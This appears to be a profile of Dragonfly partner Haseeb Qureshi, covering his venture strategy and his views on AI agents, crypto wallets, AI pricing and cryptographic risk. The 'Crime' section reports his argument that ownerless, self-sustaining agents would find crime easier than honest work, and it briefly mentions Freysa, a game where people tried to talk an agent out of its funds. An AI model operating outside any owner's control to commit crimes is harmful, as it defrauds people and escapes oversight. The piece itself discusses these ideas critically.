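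Dragonfly also avoided a disastrous investment, mostly thanks to Pack. From November 2018, he spent five or six months negotiating to invest in Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Pack told Beltran (2022), in *In 2020 Sam Bankman-Fried tweeted about a VC ‘horror story’*, that trading losses, chaotic records and secrecy put him off. Bankman-Fried said instead that Alameda rejected a low bid, and that Dragonfly came back a few months later asking to buy FTX's token.

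Another of Dragonfly's early investments was in Tornado Cash, a service that lets people make crypto transactions anonymously. In July 2025, during the trial of Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm, federal prosecutors said they were considering charges over the investment. Schwartz identifies Schmidt as the person who might have been charged. The Block's *DOJ backtracks on pursuing charges against Dragonfly for early Tornado Cash investment* (2025), citing a Dragonfly executive, reported that prosecutors reversed their position within days. In a post quoted in CryptoSlate's *DOJ clarifies Dragonfly is not a target*, Qureshi wrote that a prosecutor told the court on 28 July that neither the firm nor its principals were targets of the investigation.

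### How he thinks about investing

*How to Build a VC Firm* is based on the idea that venture returns follow a power law, in which very few investments make nearly all the money. Qureshi says the top three investments in a typical fund earn more than all the others combined.

Qureshi says that the hit rate "barely matters", and that an investor should ask of every deal whether it could pay back the entire fund. An example shows why. Suppose a $100 million fund makes 25 investments of $4 million each. One returns 50 times the money, two return 10 times, seven return 1.5 times and fifteen fail. The fund gets back $322 million, including $280 million from the top three. If it had backed another failure instead of its best investment, it would have got back $122 million. If seven of the failures had returned 1.5 times instead, it would have got back only $42 million more.

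He sorts deals by whether other investors like them and whether they work out:

| | The company succeeds | The company fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Most investors like it** | A decent return, because competition has pushed up the price | A loss |
| **Most investors don't** | Almost all of the big returns | A loss |

The reasoning is that unpopular deals are cheaper. If a company ends up worth $1 billion, someone who bought in at a $10 million valuation makes 100 times his money (ignoring the shares that it issues later), and someone who bought in at $100 million makes 10 times. Ethena belongs in the bottom left. But nobody knows which column a deal is in until years later, and a low price isn't a reason to think a deal is good, because most of the companies that other investors reject probably deserve it.

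Qureshi didn't follow the rule at first, either. He says Dragonfly's first fund wrote "tiny, meaningless checks" to as many popular companies as it could, including dYdX, Anchorage and Starkware, so that the firm could mention them to the next founder. He talks cheerfully about faking a reputation until the firm had a real one. "Dragonfly Research" was just Qureshi posting what he would otherwise have put on his blog.

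He divides the work of a venture investor into four stages:

1. **Sourcing** is finding companies that want money.
2. **Selection** is choosing among them.
3. **Winning** is getting the founder to take your money and not someone else's.
4. **Supporting** is helping the company afterwards, so that its founder recommends you to others.

Qureshi puts winning deals first, because the best founders can choose their investors. He considers selection "a pretty small part", though most people think it matters most. His view is very different from what Ravikant told him about judgment, and it is hard to reconcile with his own matrix. If the largest returns come from companies that other investors don't want, there should be little competition to invest in them, and the hard part is knowing which to pick.

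Polymarket shows how both can be true. Most investors had passed on the company. Dragonfly found it and judged it correctly, but lost the deal to the only other firm that agreed. By the logic of the power law, Dragonfly should have paid the higher price, because a deal that might return 100 times the money would still return about 77 times at a price 30% higher.

The power law also makes it hard to tell how good an investor he is. A poker player can play hundreds of thousands of hands, enough to separate skill from luck. A venture investor makes perhaps a few dozen serious investments per fund, one or two of them decide the result, and by Qureshi's own account most of the value is still tied up many years later. Ethena and Polymarket are good evidence that Dragonfly will back an unfashionable idea, but they are also the two investments that he and his partners naturally talk about.

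### His job now

Dragonfly has about 45 people in New York, San Francisco and Singapore. Schwartz describes four leaders with different jobs. Feng has the relationships, especially in Asia. Schmidt is the expert on decentralised finance (lending and trading through smart contracts), and Hadick connects the firm to conventional finance. Schwartz calls Qureshi "the ambassador".

On Qureshi's theory, this is close to the centre of the business. He thinks founders choose an investor largely for the people and their influence, since everyone's money is the same, so a partner with a podcast and a large following on X helps to win deals. A separate team at the firm then helps companies design their tokens, get them listed on exchanges and recruit executives.

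In August 2026, Qureshi (2026) wrote in *Now* that he runs Dragonfly with his partners, and there is no sign that his role has changed since. It has become harder for crypto venture funds to raise money. Only three new ones did so in the third quarter of 2026, the fewest since 2019, according to Galaxy Research figures in *Crypto Venture Investment Fell 20% to $4.5 Billion in the Third Quarter* (2026). The median fund in 2026 was $71 million, about a ninth the size of Dragonfly's. Galaxy partly blames AI, which competes for the same investors' money. Qureshi says he is spending a lot of time thinking about what AI will do to crypto, venture capital and his own job.

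## Where does he speak in public, and how did he come to comment on AI?

Qureshi publishes most of his writing first on X, as @hosseeb, and archives the longer essays on his site, haseebq.com. Since December 2021 he has also recorded The Chopping Block, a weekly crypto podcast, with Tom Schmidt and two founders, Tarun Chitra of Gauntlet and Robert Leshner of Superstate. On the show's page on his site, Qureshi says they talk about the industry "from the inside", since all four are investors or founders.

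Qureshi thinks an audience helps an investor win deals. He argues that founders have to master social media themselves, so they will expect the same of their investors. He tells colleagues to build their own followings and says it "blows my mind" that some firms discourage their staff from tweeting. This gives him a business reason to comment on whatever founders are discussing, and by the start of 2025 crypto founders were discussing AI. He had built fraud models at Airbnb and donated to AI safety years earlier, but his regular commentary on AI began with a craze within crypto.

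### Chatbots with memecoins

The craze was for "AI agents" that posted on X and had their own memecoins, tokens that people trade as a joke or a gamble. According to The Block's *Dragonfly partner predicts 'AI agent' craze will continue throughout 2025* (2025), Qureshi said these were mostly chatbots with memecoins attached, and humans controlled them behind the scenes. He made an exception for Freysa, an agent that guarded a pot of money while people paid to try to talk it into handing the money over. He expected the craze to grow through 2025 and provoke a backlash in 2026. By February 2026 he was listing chatbot tokens among crypto's stupid trends.

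He also made two longer-term predictions. The first was that AI would amplify the advantages traders already had in money, data and equipment, rather than give everyone a miniature hedge fund. Big trading firms would gain the most, and ordinary traders would have little edge. The second was that the agents that mattered would be the ones that write software. They would let a founder launch an application with $10,000 of computing instead of raising millions first. Qureshi presented this as a renaissance for crypto, but it is an awkward prediction for a venture capitalist, because such founders would have less need for his money.

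The prediction about software has held up well. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Willison describes companies surprised by how much their staff were spending on AI models.

At the end of 2025 he published a longer list, *2026 predictions* (Qureshi, 2025). He said that AI agents would still not be "paying each other" or spending any meaningful money in 2026, that wallets would stay mostly manual, and that crypto would use AI mainly for software engineering and security. A year earlier he had suggested that agents would pay each other in crypto, especially once the US had friendly rules for stablecoins. Congress passed a stablecoin law in July 2025, but he still didn't expect the payments to follow soon.

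So far he looks right about payments, though the evidence is thin. In July 2026, CoinDesk's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong criticizes crypto startups that rebrand to AI* (2026) still described payments by agents as an "emerging" business, even though Coinbase has its own system for them, x402, and good reason to promote it. But Qureshi never said how much money would be "meaningful", so it would be hard to prove him wrong. He also predicted more hacks but a smaller total loss than in 2025, which can't be checked until the full year's figures are available.

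### The self-driving wallet

Seven weeks after saying that wallets would stay mostly manual, he published his case for automating them in *Crypto was not made for humans* (Qureshi, 2026). He begins by admitting that when Dragonfly invests in a startup, the two sides sign a legal contract, even though both have engineers who can write and audit smart contracts. If something goes wrong, he trusts a judge, but not Ethereum, to do something reasonable.

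He also says that after ten years in crypto he is still scared every time he signs a large transaction, which rarely happens with a bank wire. One danger is address poisoning, in which a scammer plants a lookalike address in someone's transaction history and hopes he will copy it the next time he pays. Another is blind signing, which means approving a transaction without being able to read what it does. Crypto's enthusiasts used to blame careless users for such losses, and Qureshi largely agreed with them. He now thinks that humans were the wrong users. His argument runs roughly as follows:

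1. An agent can check every address and audit a contract in seconds, and it doesn't get tired.
2. A legal contract is hard to predict. Nobody knows in advance which state's courts will hear a dispute, which clauses will survive, or who the judge and jury will be, and the case can take years.
3. A smart contract does exactly what its code says. Two agents can negotiate the terms, test the code, prove mathematically that it meets a specification, and commit to it within minutes.
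4. The banking system lets only people, businesses and governments own money, while a crypto wallet works for any software that holds its key.
5. Agents will therefore prefer crypto, and people will use crypto through agents.

He calls the result a self-driving wallet, meaning a crypto wallet that an AI agent operates on its owner's behalf. He described how it might work in a podcast interview that March, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026). The owner says he wants less risk, and the agent compares 14 lending services, picks the best and shows him a list of steps to approve. Qureshi expects that the owner will eventually stop approving the steps because his approval adds nothing. The owner may never learn which service has his money, so the services will have to compete on the terms they offer, and a famous name won't help them much.

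The third step is the weakest. Code is predictable in that it always runs as written, but people can write the wrong thing. Bancor's contract worked as designed while front-runners took money from its users. A mathematical proof wouldn't have helped unless someone had thought to include front-running in the specification. And if a contract is supposed to pay when a rug arrives, somebody still has to report whether it did.

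Qureshi likes courts because a judge can fix a mistake that nobody foresaw. Even if an agent handles code well, the owner of a self-driving wallet will want that too, because he bears the loss when something goes wrong.

Diogo Monica, a general partner at Haun Ventures, another crypto fund, would gain if AI agents needed crypto. But he was skeptical that commerce between agents requires new blockchain systems, according to CoinDesk's *Bitwise CEO says AI Is ‘Unstoppable freight train’ for Crypto* (2026).

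### Five percent

Within days of publishing the essay, Qureshi himself played the skeptic in a debate with Arjun Sethi, co-chief executive of the crypto exchange Kraken, at NEARCON, a conference in San Francisco. According to CoinDesk's report, *Kraken’s co-CEO could trust AI with 100% of his crypto* (Nijkerk, 2026), each was asked what share of his own portfolio an AI could manage better today. Qureshi said 5% and Sethi said 100%. People often summarise these figures as the share of his crypto each man would trust to AI, which is slightly different. Sethi was then asked whether he would put all his crypto into an autonomous agent within a year, and he said he would do so in the next six to twelve months. The report gives no answer from Qureshi to that second question.

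Qureshi objected that something that works with money only 90% of the time is useless for real economic activity, and that even 95% isn't reliable enough. The arithmetic supports him, because an agent that gets each payment right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of making 20 payments without a mistake, if its errors are independent. At 99.9%, the chance is 98%. Sethi replied that the technology was improving exponentially and that defences would grow along with the risks. His company, Kraken, was weeks or months from offering customers something similar.

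Qureshi's essay and his caution on stage differ mostly because they cover different time horizons. In the essay he looks ten years ahead and says the change won't happen overnight, while "five percent" was about February 2026. He discussed the years between in the Bankless interview. He thought OpenAI would make people approve each purchase for probably another five years, because the liability was too great. He expected card companies to insist on a human too, since their refund rules assume that a person made the purchase. Meanwhile, he expected hobbyists using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, to let their agents spend stablecoins freely and accept the losses.

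But the essay also says that agents working together is "already happening". Its evidence is Moltbook, a forum where agents post, and Conway, a project launched the day before the essay whose agents have to earn the money for their own computing. At NEARCON he warned people not to base their view of technology on Twitter demos, but Moltbook and Conway were much the same kind of evidence. By March he was calling Conway an experiment and dismissing stories of fully automated businesses as hype.

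He is also inconsistent about how reliable agents are. Early in the Bankless interview he says that an agent never skips a step or fails to follow its instructions. Later he mentions one that mistakenly sent a beggar $40,000 instead of about $300, and predicts many more such stories. The second description is more realistic, and only that one fits "five percent".

### Crime

The podcast opened with its most alarming clip, in which Qureshi says crime is the thing agents can do more easily than humans. He was talking about "self-sovereign" agents, which have no owner in control and must support themselves. He reached this conclusion by ruling out the honest ways they could earn money.

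An AI agent can't take a job, because it would only be reselling computing power that the customer could buy directly from a company like Anthropic. It can't trade for a living, because if a standard model could make money that way, the trading firm Jane Street would already be running 5,000 copies on faster connections. It could start a business, but on its own it would have the same idea as every other copy of the model, so it would need a human to give it an unusual idea to start from. It doesn't need that help to commit crimes, and it is well suited to them because it works around the clock, writes good code, plays roles well and can't go to jail.

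His argument is persuasive about the incentives, but it overstates how free such an agent would be. The police can arrest whoever launched it. An agent that runs on Anthropic's models stops when Anthropic closes the account, and the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze its money. The threat he describes comes mostly from agents that run freely downloadable models on anonymously rented servers. Qureshi called a world full of such agents dystopian, though he thought some were inevitable.

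The remark also supports his February essay in a way he didn't state. If nobody can sue an agent, a self-enforcing contract is about the only kind worth signing with one.

### The 149-person company

His June 2026 essay is about AI rather than crypto. It starts from a finding by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which bought the AI subscriptions that programmers use and ran them to their limits. According to *The Subsidized AGI Economy* (Cuofano, 2026), a $200 monthly plan from OpenAI delivered up to $14,000 of usage at the per-token prices developers pay (tokens are the small chunks of text by which AI companies meter use). A comparable plan from Anthropic delivered $8,000.

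Many people concluded that the AI companies were selling at a huge loss. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites estimates that they spend $8 to $14 for each dollar of revenue. In *The Rise of the 149-Person Company*, Qureshi answers that a subscription, like a gym membership, can be generous because most people barely use it. He cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Anthropic breaks even on one of its cheaper plans if customers use 20% of their allowance.

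How good this answer is depends on the plan. SemiAnalysis assumes that 75% of the per-token price is gross margin, so $8,000 of usage costs Anthropic about $2,000 to provide. Anthropic therefore breaks even on a $200 plan when the average customer uses 10% of the limit. For OpenAI's plan, the figure is under 6%. People who pay $200 a month probably don't leave their subscriptions unused.

The main argument starts from the fact that Anthropic doesn't offer these plans to organisations with more than 150 seats, which pay $20 a seat plus the full price of every token. Qureshi suggests thinking of the margin as a tax on AI labour, at 75% for big companies and about zero for startups. An extra token is free for startups until they reach their limit, so they can experiment all night, while engineers at big companies have to watch how many tokens they use.

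He draws two conclusions:

- **Jobs will disappear in an unexpected place.** Big companies may find it too expensive to replace their staff with AI. They will lose business to startups that use it heavily, then lay people off because sales have fallen, and the startups will never create the old jobs again.
- **Companies will try to stay under the limit.** French labour law imposes many extra duties on firms with 50 employees, and a lot of French firms stop just short of that. Qureshi expects fast-growing companies to bunch at 149 seats in the same way.

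Willison confirms the premise that large customers now pay per token while individual plans are far cheaper. The first conclusion is plausible, although big companies can also switch to cheaper models, as Qureshi concedes. The second is harder to believe. French employers can't choose a different labour code, but a company that outgrows Anthropic's plan can consider a competitor's. If the limit counts only seats, the company can also give seats only to the people who write code. AI companies can also change their prices at any time. Qureshi notes that GitHub Copilot has already moved to charging by use, but he thinks the new style of company may already be established by the time the others follow.

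### The dispute with Justin Drake

In October 2026, Qureshi argued with Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, about AI breaking the signatures that protect crypto wallets. Each wallet has a private key, which signs transactions, and a public key, which lets others check the signatures. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public one. If an AI found one, a thief could empty any wallet whose public key was visible.

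Drake has since quantified the danger in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026). He rates today's signatures at about 128 bits of security, which means the best known attack takes around 2^128 steps. He thinks a government could break 80 bits, and a large cluster of graphics chips about 60. To get from 128 to 80, someone would have to find an attack 2^48 (roughly 280 trillion) times faster. Faster computers won't provide that speedup any time soon, so it would take a new mathematical idea.

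Drake worries that AI is getting good at finding such ideas. He was responding to a report that Anthropic's researchers had found an attack that is, in theory, much faster against some lattice schemes, a family of codes that many people hope will withstand quantum computers. Wallet signatures use different mathematics, so the result doesn't break them. But Drake considers both kinds vulnerable because attackers can exploit their rich algebraic structure.

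Qureshi proposed a way to recover funds using hashes. A hash function scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards, and it has much less structure to attack. Recovery schemes of this kind generally rely on the fact that modern wallets produce their private keys by hashing a secret list of words. A thief who cracked a private key still wouldn't know the words, so the network could stop accepting ordinary signatures and release each wallet's money to whoever proved they knew its words.

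This could rescue a lot of people, but the network would have to agree on the change and make it before the thieves finished. It also wouldn't help owners of the oldest coins, who never had a list of words. Drake wants to replace the signatures before anyone breaks them, and Ethereum's proposed upgrade would switch to signatures built on hashes. He estimates that freely available models are about nine months behind the best unreleased ones, which might give networks time to move if a leading lab found the attack first and kept the method secret. Even then, some owners wouldn't move their coins in time, so a network might want both plans.

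### What he discloses, and what he rarely discusses

Qureshi makes money when crypto does well, and he is open about that in general terms. He begins the February essay with "We're a crypto fund". But in the same essay he names Ethena as a service that agents might use, without mentioning that Dragonfly backed it. His predictions for 2026 end with a note that he is an investor in many of the assets he mentions, but he doesn't say which. The June essay has no disclosure, though a theory in which startups beat big companies is convenient for someone who funds startups.

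He doesn't always promote his investments. He told Bankless that when someone asked what to buy based on his theory about agents, he said he didn't know. He thought agents might use the same services as everyone else and raise demand for all of them, leaving little new to invest in. That would still benefit a firm with holdings across crypto.

He has said very little about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, or about how governments should regulate AI. His warning about self-sovereign agents comes closest. In the February essay he asks who is liable when an agent acts on its own or someone manipulates it, and how a bank would check an agent for money laundering, but he uses these questions to argue for crypto and doesn't propose any rules. He also told Bankless that some customers would certainly lose money if AI models handled crypto, and that AI companies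 avoid training their models to do so partly because they fear the blame.
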